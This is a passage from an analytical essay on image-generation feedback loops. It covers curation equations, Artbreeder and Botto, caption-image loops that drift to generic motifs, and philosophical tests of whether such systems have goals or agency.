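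MacRumors repeats OpenAI's claim that Images 2.0 has an improved sense of "visual taste", and one promotional picture on PetaPixel has the slogan "Image generation with a point of view". If the product used such a taste to judge its own drafts, whatever the subject, that taste would be a better candidate for a value than any single plan. The system card doesn't describe any such judging, and better-looking pictures could equally come from preference tuning without it.

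Plans are also short-lived. A plan for the moon poster guides that poster, and the next user's request starts without it. Within a conversation, earlier pictures and instructions can carry over. OpenAI says that Images 2.5 is better at preserving earlier changes across a series of edits. In Google's interface, a developer continues a conversation by sending the ID of the previous exchange. If a request includes neither that ID nor a copy of the earlier material, the model has no record of what it was doing.

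Some chatbots also keep notes about a user between conversations, so a user's liking for watercolours could carry over from one month to the next. The standards that last across all users are in the model's weights, the system instructions and the filters, and the company can replace any of these without the model's involvement. Google did something close to this when it switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

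## How users and models change each other

Users' choices between pictures can affect how later models are trained. Midjourney generates four pictures for a prompt, and the user can then ask for a larger version of a favourite. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, point out that JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney pictures, contains only the ones that users enlarged. A model trained on JourneyDB therefore learns from the pictures those users picked and not from the ones they passed over.

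On the co-evolutionary account, models and users change each other in a cycle. A model generates several pictures, and people keep some. Developers train the next model partly on the kept pictures, so it produces more like them. Seeing more of these pictures may change what people like, and therefore what they keep next time. If the account is right, a default such as soft golden light could become dominant even if it wasn't very common in the original training pictures or very popular with the first users.

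### The curation equation

Ferbach and colleagues put the first three steps of the cycle into an equation. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, later added the fourth. In their notation, each round of training changes the model like this:

*p*_next(*x*) = (1 − η) *p*_ref(*x*) + η *p*(*x*) *H*(*x*)

The variable *x* is a kind of picture, such as a sunset, and *p*(*x*) and *p*_next(*x*) are its shares of the current and next models' output. The reference data is a fixed collection, usually of real photographs, that developers mix into the training data every round, and *p*_ref(*x*) is the share of *x* in it. The number η is the fraction of the training data that users picked from the model's own output. *H*(*x*) is the factor by which picking makes *x* more or less common. If *H*(*x*) is 1.1 for sunsets, they are 10% more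 common among the picked pictures than among the offered ones.

To calculate *H*, the researchers assume that users see *K* pictures at a time and pick one. The probability of picking a picture is proportional to exp(τ*r*(*x*)), where *r*(*x*) is the reward, a number for how much users like that kind of picture, and τ sets how sharply they choose. With two pictures and τ at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. *H* then follows:

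*H*(*x*) = average of *K* exp(τ*r*(*x*)) / (exp(τ*r*(*x*)) + Σ exp(τ*r*(*x*ⱼ)))

The sum runs over the other *K* − 1 pictures on the screen, and the average runs over all the pictures the model might offer there. *H* cannot exceed *K*, so choosing between two pictures can at most double a kind's share in one round. The equation also assumes that each new model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data, which no real model does.

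Suppose a model draws only two kinds of picture, A in warm light and B in cool light, and draws each half the time. It offers pictures in pairs, and users who see one of each pick A 60% of the time. If A's share of the output is *p*, both pictures are A with probability *p*², and the pair is mixed with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A's share of the picked pictures is therefore *p*² + 0.6 × 2*p*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to

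*p*_next = *p* + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*)

when the developers train only on picked pictures. A rises from 50% to 55% after one round, about 89% after ten and almost 99% after twenty.

No one intended cool light to disappear. The users only chose between two pictures at a time, and when one had warm light and the other cool, they picked the cool one 40% of the time. Someone who slightly prefers warm light might still be sorry to lose cool light entirely. The developers may have wanted only to reuse popular pictures. The users' slight preference stayed the same, but in each round they chose from a mix that earlier rounds had already shifted toward warm light.

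Reference data limits the drift. If the reference pictures are half A and half B, the same preference leads to these shares of A:

| Reference pictures in each round | A after ten rounds | A in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 100% |
| 10% | 75% | 79% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 90% | 51% | 51% |

### What follows if tastes stay fixed

Ferbach and colleagues assumed that users' tastes never change. They proved that a model trained only on pictures that users picked drifts towards the kinds with the highest reward until no others are left. The average reward rises faster when the offered pictures differ more in reward, so this increase slows as variety disappears. Kinds that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions to one another, and a kind that the first model never drew can't appear later.

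They also found that when users choose from a very large number of pictures, *t* rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as ideal preference tuning with β = 1/*t*, where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Ten rounds correspond to a β of 0.1, which was low enough in the earlier example to turn a 73% majority into near-unanimity. This process needs no reward model, and the developers may not know that they are tuning for anything.

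When the training data also includes real pictures, the average reward still ends up higher than at the start, but the model stays within a fixed distance of the real pictures. The proof of that limit applies only if the picked pictures make up less than 1/*K* of the training data, where *K* is the number of pictures in each choice. On Midjourney, which offers four, that means less than a quarter.

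Ferbach and colleagues ran their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and frogs. They used a program to choose pictures because hiring people would have been slow. In each round, an image model made 50,000 pictures. A classifier, a network that sorts pictures into the ten classes, rated how likely each one was to be a plane, and the program kept 2,500, favouring those with the highest ratings. Over ten rounds, the model's output narrowed to planes.

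In another test, the program favoured any picture that the classifier could sort with confidence, whatever its class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so this seemingly neutral rule made the proportions increasingly uneven. When the researchers mixed two parts real photographs with one part picked pictures, the classes stayed roughly even.

### What follows if tastes drift

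Wei and colleagues describe users' shared taste as a list of numbers, *w*, with one number for each feature of a picture, such as colour or subject. A second list, φ(*x*), describes how strongly a kind of picture has each feature. The reward *r*(*x*) is high when the two lists point in the same direction. After each round, taste moves towards whatever the new model shows:

*w*_next = (1 − α) *w* + α φ̄(*p*_next)

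φ̄(*p*_next) is the average of the features over the new model's output, and α is the rate of drift. At an α of 0.01, taste moves 1% of the way towards that average in each round. The researchers also cap the length of *w* at 1, which changes nothing here if *w* starts within the cap.

Drift can create a preference where there was none. Suppose users like warm and cool light equally, but the first model happens to draw warm light 55% of the time. If users' tastes were fixed, that share would never change. With drift, taking α = 0.1 and τ = 5 and treating warm and cool light as separate features, users barely notice the difference at first. As they get used to warm light, they pick it slightly more often, which makes it more common. By the tenth round, the model draws warm light about 90% of the time, and users given one picture of each kind pick the warm one about 80% of the time. If the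 first model had drawn cool light 55% of the time, the same would have happened with cool light.

Wei and colleagues prove that when such systems train only on picked pictures, any kind of picture can take over completely, and one with a sufficient head start will. They call this "winner lock-in". They also prove that when developers mix in enough reference data, the model and its users settle into a single stable state, wherever they started.

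The conditions in the proofs are much stricter than this summary suggests. For kinds of picture with no features in common, the lock-in proof applies only if the favourite already makes up more than 87.5% of the output and users' taste closely matches it. It therefore shows that a near-monopoly becomes total. The takeover from 55% in the example comes from running the equations. The proof of a single stable state requires more than five-sixths of the data to be reference data, even when users choose almost at random. If users choose as sharply as they do in the researchers' own tests, fewer than one picture in ten billion could be one that users picked. Those tests used one in ten. The researchers acknowledge that their limits assume the worst case.

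Tests on the CIFAR-10 image dataset used simulated users. About a tenth of the first model's pictures showed planes, and the users began with a strong preference for planes. After 20 rounds of training only on pictures the users picked, planes made up more than 95% of the output. When the users began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. When nine-tenths of the training data was real photographs, the classes stayed nearly even whichever preference the users began with.

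These results show that real networks can behave much as the equations predict, despite their training errors. They are weak evidence about changing tastes, because α was only 0.01, which let users move at most 18% of the way towards what the model showed them over 20 rounds. The users also already preferred the class that took over, so the lock-in would have been almost the same if their tastes had been fixed.

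Developers can steer the loop more deliberately by choosing the reference pictures. In one test, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, although the simulated users preferred planes. An algorithm chose which real photographs to add, and all four classes stayed above 8% even though users' picks made up two-thirds of the training data. With an even mix of photographs and only half the data from users, all four fell below 8%. A developer who selects reference data this way has a goal for the loop's output and a way to reach it, whatever the users prefer.

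Users can also steer a model deliberately. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated people who submit misleading choices to pull a model away from what others want, and found that a limited amount of real data did not prevent this.

### Remix parties on Artbreeder

The clearest evidence from real users comes from Artbreeder, a website where people combine and alter one another's generated pictures. The site hosts a daily "remix party" that begins with one posted picture. Users remix any entry they like, keeping some aspect of the original and adding a twist. For *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026) collected 130,882 pictures from 368 parties over 13 months.

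The researchers used half of the parties to train a program that estimates how common each kind of picture is, and analysed the other half. A picture counted as novel if the program rated it as uncommon, and as complex if another program divided it into many segments. Over the course of a party, pictures became slightly less novel, less complex and more similar to the pictures they came from. When the researchers looked through the collection, the pictures seemed to converge on a few themes, such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture.

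The convergence is weaker than this description suggests. A picture that appeared one standard deviation (a measure of spread) later in a party was only 0.01 standard deviations less novel. By comparison, when a parent picture was one standard deviation more novel, its offspring were 0.46 standard deviations more novel. Time also had a more consistent effect than the number of remixes since the first picture. Pictures further down a chain of remixes were no less novel and were very slightly more complex. The researchers identified the attractors from their own impressions and did not formally test for them.

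The study also separates two kinds of selection, likes and remixes, that the curation equation treats as one. A picture one unit more novel got about 4% more likes but about 1% fewer remixes, and a picture one unit more complex got about 7% fewer remixes. Youngblood and colleagues compare this to hip-hop, where producers often sample plain drum breaks because they are easy to alter. Users may admire a strange, crowded picture but remix a simpler one. The remix result calls for caution because the researchers' model explained only 9% of the variation in how often users remixed a picture.

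If the pattern holds, the direction of a feedback loop depends on which user choices are used to train the model. Training on the most-liked entries would slightly favour novelty, and training on the most-remixed entries would favour plainness, even if the developers had no view about novelty.

Artbreeder users feed pictures back into the image models as inputs, so the pictures can drift without any retraining. This drift doesn't show where the attractors come from, but Youngblood and colleagues suspect a mixture of human habits, the models' training data and the site's customs. Some users may also deliberately choose steampunk because they expect others to like it, in which case part of the drift comes from ordinary human intentions.

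### Botto and its voters

Botto is an art project built around this kind of loop. The German artist Mario Klingemann designed it, and a community called BottoDAO governs it. According to Botto's documentation, a program combines random words and phrases into prompts, and several open image models turn them into as many as 70,000 pictures a week. A "taste model" then selects 350 for the community to vote on. Each week, the project mints one winner (records it on a blockchain as an item people can buy) and auctions it.

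The votes affect later pictures in several ways. The prompt program reuses features of prompts that led to popular pictures, and the taste model learns to predict the voting. In an example from Botto's introductory guide, a popular picture with flowers leads to more floral words in the prompts and more floral pictures in the selection. Votes also change how much of the pool each image model supplies. The project drops a model if its share of the taste model's selection falls below 5% and the voting doesn't bring it back up.

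Botto's development over time comes from changes in the wording of the requests, the choice of image models and the filter on the results. The image models get no further training from the votes, so this development doesn't show that any of them has acquired a taste. If the system has anything like a lasting standard, it is in the taste model, which voters train and which ranks thousands of pictures every week.

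Yu and Wohl (2026), in *Who Chooses the Artwork?*, describe Botto's agency as "distributed but asymmetrical". Voters influence what the system makes, but they see only what it has already selected. In 2022, they saw 350 of about 4,000 pictures a week, or roughly one in eleven. If the system made 70,000, 350 would be one in 200. In recent periods, the taste model has also chosen every thirteenth work without a vote, picking the picture most closely related to the previous twelve winners. Yu and Wohl base their account on the project's documents, so it shows how the parts fit together but not how much the voters change the pictures. One could measure that by running the same system with shuffled votes and comparing the results.

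The project also has safeguards against the lock-in that the equations predict. In training, 500 votes from separate people carry more weight than 2,000 from one person, and the taste model is designed to include pictures unlike those it has shown before. The documentation describes Botto as "a fully autonomous artist", but its makers chose these safeguards against repetition, and Klingemann still adjusts how the system uses the votes.

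Klingemann acknowledged to Fortune (2025) that voters may be torn between choosing what they like and choosing what they expect to sell, so votes may not reflect taste. A taste model trained on both kinds of vote learns a mixture of the two, and nobody can tell from the votes alone which kind each one is.

### Whether generated pictures change what people like

The last step of the cycle is the hardest to establish. Wei and colleagues support it with three studies of writing. One found that help from a language model changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write. Another found that writing with an opinionated assistant shifts people's views on the topic, and the third that stories written with AI help resemble one another more. These studies show that generated material can influence people, but none measures whether people come to like the kind of picture a model keeps showing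 them. People can also write in a certain way without preferring it.

People often like things more after seeing them a few times, which psychologists call mere exposure, so there is some reason to expect users' taste to move towards what a model shows them. But people also get bored, and a style that seemed striking in the first hundred pictures can become tiresome by the thousandth. The drift equation leaves out boredom, since it assumes that taste always moves towards the average of what the model shows.

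The Artbreeder results fit that equation rather poorly. If familiarity steadily increased liking, the common kinds of picture would probably get the most likes, but the unusual ones did slightly better. This is only weak evidence, because the study measured how unusual a picture was in the whole collection, not how often a particular user had seen that kind, and it didn't track anyone's taste over time.

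Choices on a generator's website can't settle the matter either. If users pick more golden light than they did a year ago, their taste may have changed, the model may have become better at golden light, or people who dislike it may have left. A proper test would randomly assign people to see different pictures for several weeks. One group might see glossy generated portraits, another plain photographs, and a third glossy portraits by human photographers, to separate the effect of generators from the effect of gloss. Every group would choose between new pictures before and after those weeks, including paintings and photographs that no generator made. If the first group's preferences shifted and the shift was still there a month later, the last step of the cycle would have direct support.

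For pictures, the evidence behind this step is therefore indirect and weak. The rest of the account doesn't depend on it, because a small, fixed preference was enough to take A to 89%. Only the stronger claim that the machine partly shapes users' own standards requires their taste to change.

### The analogy with natural selection

Repeatedly varying, selecting and copying pictures looks a lot like evolution. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes people's choices among AI systems as an evolutionary selection process in which human preferences shape how machines behave. Natural selection produced animals with aims despite having none itself. If the same kind of process acts on image models, perhaps they could acquire aims that nobody gave them.

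The fact that a trait went through selection is not, by itself, evidence that it involves a goal. A polar bear's thick fur and a wolf's pursuit of a deer both evolved because they helped ancestors survive. The wolf has a goal, and it changes direction when the deer does. The fur has none. It keeps the bear warm in the same way whatever happens, and if someone shaves off a patch, the remaining fur does not compensate.

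The difference seems to depend on the problem the trait solves. A fixed response works well for cold, which is much the same every winter. Deer run in unpredictable directions, so a wolf that tracks them and corrects its course will catch more of them than one that always runs straight ahead. Selection favours goals where correcting for obstacles works better than a fixed habit.

A model that comes to make more golden pictures is more like an animal growing fur than one pursuing a goal. In the curation equation, a kind of picture becomes more common because its share is multiplied by *H*, and the model does not have to represent golden light as a goal. A model that had only become more likely to produce golden light would collect users' clicks, as would a model that pursued it, and users could not favour one over the other as long as their pictures looked alike.

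People can breed a desire into an animal for their own purposes, and the desire still belongs to the animal. Breeders selected sheepdogs that herd well, and many sheepdogs plainly want to herd, even when there are only children or ducks to round up. Breeders also gave bulldogs flat faces because they liked the look, but that trait reflects the breeders' taste and not anything the dog wants. For an image model, whether users' clicks selected something like the bulldog's face or something like the sheepdog's desire matters more than the fact that humans did the selecting.

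### What would have to be inherited and selected

Selection could give an image model an aim only if some models already had a mechanism that represents an outcome and corrects towards it, while others lacked it or had a weaker one. Later models would also have to inherit that mechanism. Han and colleagues note that biological evolution works on heritable mechanisms rather than on behaviour itself, and the analogy with curation is weakest here.

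In the curation equation, only pictures pass from one model to the next. A new model trained from scratch on those pictures learns how they look but doesn't receive the mechanism that made them. It might develop a similar mechanism if that were the easiest way to produce such pictures, but a simpler one might work just as well. Inheritance is more direct when developers continue to train the same network, as Wei and colleagues did, because the new model starts from the old one's weights.

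*Evolutionary Retrofitting* (Videau, Zameshina and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that is closer to literal evolution. It can vary a few settings of a finished model, or the starting noise for a picture, and use people's ratings to decide which variations to try next. A few dozen to a few hundred ratings can be enough. But these changes only adjust numerical values and leave most of the network as it was, so selection has very little room to build a mechanism that pursues a goal.

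For selection to favour a goal-directed mechanism, the mechanism would also have to produce better results than a fixed tendency could. It would have few chances to do so on single pictures from simple prompts, and more on longer tasks. A product that has to keep one character recognisable across eight pictures, or repair a poster after a failed draft, might do better if it represented the intended result and checked its work against it. If developers kept the versions that users preferred on such tasks and built the next ones from their weights, selection could favour goal-directed mechanisms.

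Even that would mostly produce a system that is good at pursuing the user's goal. To have an aim of its own, in the sheepdog's sense, the system would have to follow the same standard across many requests, including some where the user wanted something else. Users would normally select against such an aim, since they tend to reject pictures that ignore what they asked for. It could still spread if it rarely caused a noticeable conflict, or if the mechanism that made the system depart from requests also improved its pictures.

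Klingemann told Fortune that the money Botto makes by selling its images "keeps it alive". According to the documentation, the project doesn't currently use sale prices or weekly wins in training, so a high price can help pay for the next week's pictures without making the features that fetched it more common. A researcher looking for aims that arose through selection would do better to compare the first and last models of a long curation loop, damaging a half-made picture in each to see whether the later model is better at steering back to the users' favourite.

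## What happens when image systems run without a person choosing

In a curation loop, people pick the pictures, so it is hard to separate their aims from any aims the system might have. One way to look for aims in the system itself is to take the people out and let the models work from their own output.

### A loop of pictures and captions

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected two models in a loop in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture from a prompt. LLaVA, a language model that can process images, described the picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. Nobody chose between pictures, and neither model's weights changed.

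To get starting prompts with little in common, the researchers had a language model write one-sentence scenes. A program then tried 2,000 times to replace the least distinctive scene in a set of 100 with a more distinctive one. The researchers ran each of the 100 final prompts at seven settings of temperature, which controls how much chance affects LLaVA's choice of words, for 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

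The descriptions soon had little to do with the starting prompts. On a scale where 0 means the same content and 1 means roughly no relation, the average distance from the prompt levelled off at about 0.85 for the lowest temperatures and 0.87 for the highest. The amount of change from one description to the next became steady after about 20 rounds.

The runs also ended with similar motifs. A program sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night, palatial rooms, sports scenes and food. The same motifs appeared at every temperature. Hintze and colleagues call them "visual elevator music" and, in their abstract, describe the results as "nearly identical visuals".

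That description is too strong. The sorting method splits any collection into however many groups the researchers specify, and they chose 12 because adding more groups beyond that helped little. One of the groups covers both landscapes and animals. The runs did converge on a short list of familiar kinds of scene, which is still surprising given how varied the prompts were.

Hintze and colleagues also paired four image generators with four captioning models and ran each pair from 40 of the prompts. These runs ended in clusters of similar pictures too. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round, and the choice of image generator only 0.2%. These figures measure how fast the content changed, not where it ended up, so the generators may still have influenced the motifs. But the figures don't support the idea that the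 image generator drove the drift.

### How a run loses its subject

One run began with a prompt about a prime minister studying strategy documents and trying to win support for a fragile peace deal while war threatened. The first picture showed a man in a suit against a background of newsprint. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, which then turned into a luxurious room. Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* reprints a news release from the journal's publisher that describes the 34th picture as a classical library and the 100th as a sitting room with red sofas and drapes.

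Each change makes sense on its own. A picture can hardly show that a peace deal is fragile, so that part of the story probably disappeared in the first image. A picture of a man in a suit and some newsprint gives a model no basis for mentioning a prime minister. If the description includes someone reading, a library is a likely setting. If a later 50-word description covers only the shelves and windows, the next picture can match it without including a reader.

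Each captioning step discards detail, and each drawing step fills the gaps with defaults. The next caption describes those defaults as if someone had asked for them. Elgammal (2026) points out in *‘Visual elevator music’* that captioning loses detail whether a person or a machine does it, and that only the most stable elements survive many such translations.

The same process can change the people in a picture. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), the captioning model had to describe only a person's activity or emotion. Such a caption can easily leave out the person's age, so the image generator has to supply one. Over the rounds, the people tended to become younger, and in pictures of emotions more of them looked like women.

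A small calculation shows how a loop can forget where it started without aiming at anything. Suppose it can draw only offices and lighthouses. In each round, an office has a 4% chance of turning into a lighthouse, and a lighthouse has a 1% chance of turning into an office, perhaps because a lighthouse is harder to leave out of a caption. If *p* is the share of runs that show a lighthouse, then

*p*_next = *p* + 0.04(1 − *p*) − 0.01*p*

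The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, which happens at *p* = 0.8. The gap between the current share and 0.8 shrinks by 5% each round:

| Round | Lighthouses, if every run starts with an office | Lighthouses, if every run starts with a lighthouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 51% | 87% |
| 100 | 80% | 80% |

After 100 rounds, the starting picture makes almost no difference. A single run can still change abruptly, since a lighthouse lasts 100 rounds on average before it turns into an office.

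Hintze and colleagues let some runs continue for up to 1,000 rounds. According to the news release, the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later. The researchers say they explored these long runs only superficially, so it's unclear whether some motifs last longer than others.

### Loops that did not settle

Two earlier experiments also lost their starting subjects but didn't converge in the same way. In *Mimesis and Machinic Agency*, Negueruela del Castillo, Neri and Ballesteros Zapata (2024) connected an older version of Stable Diffusion in a loop with CLIP Interrogator, a program that describes pictures by choosing from a large stock of terms. They began one test with a white dot on a black background. The program's descriptions included a moon among clouds and "humpty dumpty in form of an egg". Plain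 shapes quickly became scenes full of objects, and the researchers report that the loop never made a complex scene simple again. It stayed with one theme for a while and then moved to another.

In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Conde, Cheung and colleagues had GPT-4o describe pictures and DALL-E 3 draw new ones from the descriptions. They started from 60 photographs and ran the loop for 40 generations. A child with a frisbee on a beach turned into robed figures beneath a mandala surrounded by planets. By the last generation, only 40% of the pictures still contained the kind of subject the original photograph had been chosen to show, such as a person or a train. Yet runs that began with different photographs didn't become more alike.

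The difference has several possible reasons, including that GPT-4o could write much longer descriptions than LLaVA's 50 words and that its runs were shorter. Loops like these often seem to lose the original subject, but they don't seem to often end with the same set of motifs. Whether they do may depend on the models and on how long the captions can be.

### Attractors and goals

An attractor is a state that a process drifts towards from many starting points. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a ball. The ball rolls there wherever in the bowl someone lets it go, and it rolls back if someone nudges it. Although this can look like determination, the ball will stop against a piece of cardboard placed in its way, whereas a dog will walk round a fence to reach its dinner.

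A ball rolling downhill and a dog heading for its dinner both return to their course after a push, so a push can't distinguish an attractor from a goal. Blocking the usual route can distinguish them, because the dog represents its dinner, or at least the dinner's location, and changes its behaviour to get there, whereas the ball only responds to the slope beneath it.

Hintze and colleagues started runs from many different points and varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters each run. Their results are good evidence of attractors, motifs that runs settle into from different starting points. But the researchers don't report blocking a run's route to a motif to see whether it would get there another way, so they didn't test for a goal.

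The loop keeps only the latest picture or description, so replacing a description halfway through has the same effect as starting a new run from the replacement. Different starting prompts led to different motifs. A run that had settled on lighthouses could therefore switch to cathedrals if its description were changed enough, which wouldn't suggest much attachment to lighthouses.

A system can have a goal without memory, since the chess program from earlier needs only the current board to aim for checkmate. But in the caption loop, LLaVA's task is to describe one picture, and Stable Diffusion's is to draw one description. The loop can reach the lighthouse without either model representing it as a goal.

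The 2024 experiment with CLIP Interrogator came closer to blocking a route, though for a practical reason. The loop sometimes produced explicit pictures that broke the models' usage rules. The researchers regenerated each one until the result was acceptable, then let the loop continue. They didn't examine the relevant question of whether the loop later returned to explicit material.

### Letting a model choose

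Unlike the caption loop, the system described in *Evolution & Foundation* (Banarse, Todd and colleagues, 2026) compares pictures and keeps the better ones, based on a target set by a person. Google's Gemini viewed 16 computer-generated 3D forms in pairs. From each pair, it picked the one that looked more like the target, for example a chicken, or seemed more likely to develop into it. The eight winners and a mutated copy of each made up the next generation. After 200 generations and 1,600 comparisons, a stack of spheres had become something roughly like a chicken, with an upright body and a red comb.

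This system represents an outcome and selects for it. Gemini also had a count of the generations remaining, which the researchers found essential for deciding when to explore and when to refine. But the person who wrote the prompt set the goal. Banarse and colleagues say letting the model set its own targets is still a subject of research.

The system also had attractors, which could get in the way of the goal. When the target was a diatom, a microscopic alga with a glassy shell, the forms often got stuck as sea urchins, because Gemini kept picking spiky, round shapes that partly matched the target. In other runs, the forms became tight spirals like ammonite fossils and couldn't develop heads or legs. A system that has a goal can therefore still keep arriving at a different result.

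To help the forms escape, the researchers had a simple program decide two of the eight comparisons every 20 generations, favouring visual detail over likeness to the target. One diatom run got past the sea urchins and ended with a porous, glassy disc. That resembles finding another route, but it may be partly due to the disruption that people had built in.

Another experiment had no target. Picbreeder was a website where visitors evolved abstract pictures by choosing among random variations. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the visitors with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model could start from a published picture or from random ones. It then chose among 15 variations at a time for 20 generations and published one result. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and its archive of published pictures typically filled up with dozens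 of slight variations on the same forms, such as foxes and fishbones.

Earle and colleagues then replaced some of the model's choices with random ones. The pictures became more varied, but the model still tended to begin new sessions from the same few pictures. They call this "stubborn favoritism". It is closer to a lasting preference than anything in the caption loop, because here a model compares pictures and keeps returning to some of them.

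However, random choices replaced only the model's selections within a session, never its choice of a starting picture, which is where the favouritism appeared. The favourites also depended on the settings. When the model was given its last ten steps, several archives filled with pictures of soda cans seen from above, which were almost absent when it was given more steps or fewer. This makes it less likely that the model valued those pictures, since a person who did would be unlikely to lose interest in them because she remembered a little more.

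### A test that blocks the route

The original caption loop couldn't react to an obstacle, because LLaVA received the same instruction each round and no record of earlier ones. A fairer test would give the captioning model the last ten rounds, including any changes made to its descriptions. Once a run had settled on lighthouses, a program would delete "lighthouse" and similar words from every description before passing it on. In comparison runs, it would delete an unimportant word instead.

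If lighthouses were only an attractor, the captions would still describe whatever was in the pictures, and the run would probably drift to another motif once the lighthouses were gone. If lighthouses were a goal, the model might describe a tall white tower with a lamp at the top even when the picture contained only rocks and sea. Such captions would be evidence of a goal if they appeared clearly more often than in the comparison runs. The researchers should also instruct the model to aim for lighthouses in some runs, to check that the test can detect a goal.

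### Leanings of the system or habits of photographers

Without such a test, the motifs could be the system's own leanings, which appear once users stop interfering. Hintze instead attributes them mostly to the training pictures. "The common denominator in those images is what we take pictures of," he says in the news release.

His explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the training data. It also needs refinement, since people surely photograph one another far more often than they photograph lighthouses, yet the prime minister's run ended in an empty room. The motifs probably reflect both what is common in the training pictures and what survives repeated captioning. Hintze and colleagues suggest training models on different collections and comparing the resulting motifs.

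The two readings are compatible if a leaning means only a tendency. Experiments with people give a reason to doubt the stronger claim that the system's tendencies are aims. Hintze and colleagues describe studies in which each person in a chain learned a mathematical relationship from the previous person's answers. Whatever relationship a chain began with, it tended to end with a straight line in which one quantity rose with the other. This shows what people expect when they have little information, and it could happen without anyone wanting a rising line. The lighthouses may likewise show what the models treat as likely.

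They may also be partly due to the researchers' instruction that LLaVA describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms". Such a description could easily add a storm to a calm harbour. Repeating the 700 runs with a request for a plain description would show how much of the drama came from that wording.

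## Tests of agency applied to image generators

A loop that alternates between generating pictures and captioning them can drift to a lighthouse even if nothing in the loop aims for one. Explaining what would make the lighthouse an aim requires a test of agency. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several. They disagree partly because they set out to explain different things, such as how people predict one another, how bacteria differ from rocks, or what makes an action intentional.

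### Predicting by beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it will do what its makers built it to do, as when we set an alarm clock without knowing how it works. Someone taking the intentional stance predicts that it will do what it ought to do given certain beliefs and desires. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior from the intentional stance and learn something by doing so that a description of its design wouldn't give us. His reason is that we can't see desires directly even in other people, so we already use successful prediction as evidence of them.

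Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats the most basic kind of goal as a state that a system keeps seeking or maintaining. A chess program can have the goal of capturing a queen, but a pocket calculator doesn't have the goal of getting sums right, because there is no state it keeps seeking or maintaining.

The usual objection is that the test measures the observer's ignorance, since someone who doesn't understand thermostats may get good predictions from "it wants the room warm". Dung replies that the pattern is in the system's behaviour whether or not anyone notices it. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much better the predictions must be for a system to count as an agent.

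The design description works well for the bare model. The patch equations predicted individual pictures from small networks without referring to desires. They also reproduced the three-legged trousers, which no one would have predicted from "it wants to draw trousers". No comparable equations exist for large models, but "it draws something that looks like pictures with this caption" describes most of what they do.

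The description "it wants everything to look pretty" correctly predicts how some tuned models render faces, lighting and mood. But "it draws what the reward model scores highly" predicts the same things and also the oversaturated colours that people dislike, so these models only partly meet the test.

The planning product does better. If someone orders a poster of the moon's eight phases, the easiest way to predict what the product will do is to assume that it is trying to show eight moons and believes what it has read about their order. That assumption implies that it will add a moon if one is missing, which is hard to work out from a description of the network. The prediction assumes that the product's checking works as the companies describe.

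The curation equation gives percentages for the loop, while the description "the loop wants warm light" gives only a direction. That description also wrongly suggests that the loop would resist a developer who added more photographs in cool light.

### Agency without a mind

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a test of agency that doesn't mention beliefs or desires. An agent must be interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an immediate outside cause) and adaptable (its interactions can change the rules it follows). They wanted a way to discuss the effects of software without first settling whether software has a mind. Floridi has since argued that AI separates the ability to act from the need to understand, and van Lier quotes him calling language models "intelligence-free agents". According to the description of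 a Floridi talk in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, such agents can also act without intention.

Bare and tuned models take prompts and run through their steps unaided, but no request changes their weights, so they meet two of the three conditions. A planning product can change how it responds within a conversation after a user corrects it, and the loop changes its models from one round to the next. Both therefore meet all three conditions, though the planning product does so only if one ignores that its weights also stay the same. Floridi and Sanders allow for this, since they hold that whether a system is an agent depends on which features an observer considers.

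The test is weak because a spam filter that learns from every message its owner deletes would also pass, and hardly anyone thinks a spam filter wants anything. Floridi's definition of "agent" is useful for studying how a system affects people, but it can't be used to determine whether an image generator has goals of its own, because he deliberately left that question out.

Dung avoids a single verdict and rates systems on five dimensions:

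- goal-directedness
- autonomy, which at its lowest level means starting to act without being told to
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help
- planning
- intentionality, or acting for reasons

A bacterium has a little of the first three and none of the last two. The planning product is almost the opposite. It may plan quite well, but it waits for a prompt, and apart from actions like web searches, it affects the world only when a person uses its pictures. Botto, the art project whose community votes on pictures, starts somewhat more of its work on its own, because a program writes its prompts. These differences help explain why people argue about whether a generator is "more" of an agent than an animal.

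### Norms of one's own

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde started from living things. They objected that many definitions of agency depend on other undefined terms, such as "perception", "action" and "goal", an objection that *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) repeats. Their account has three main conditions. An agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings. It must be a source of activity that regulates its exchanges with those surroundings, not only something they act on. It must also act according to norms that come from its own organisation.

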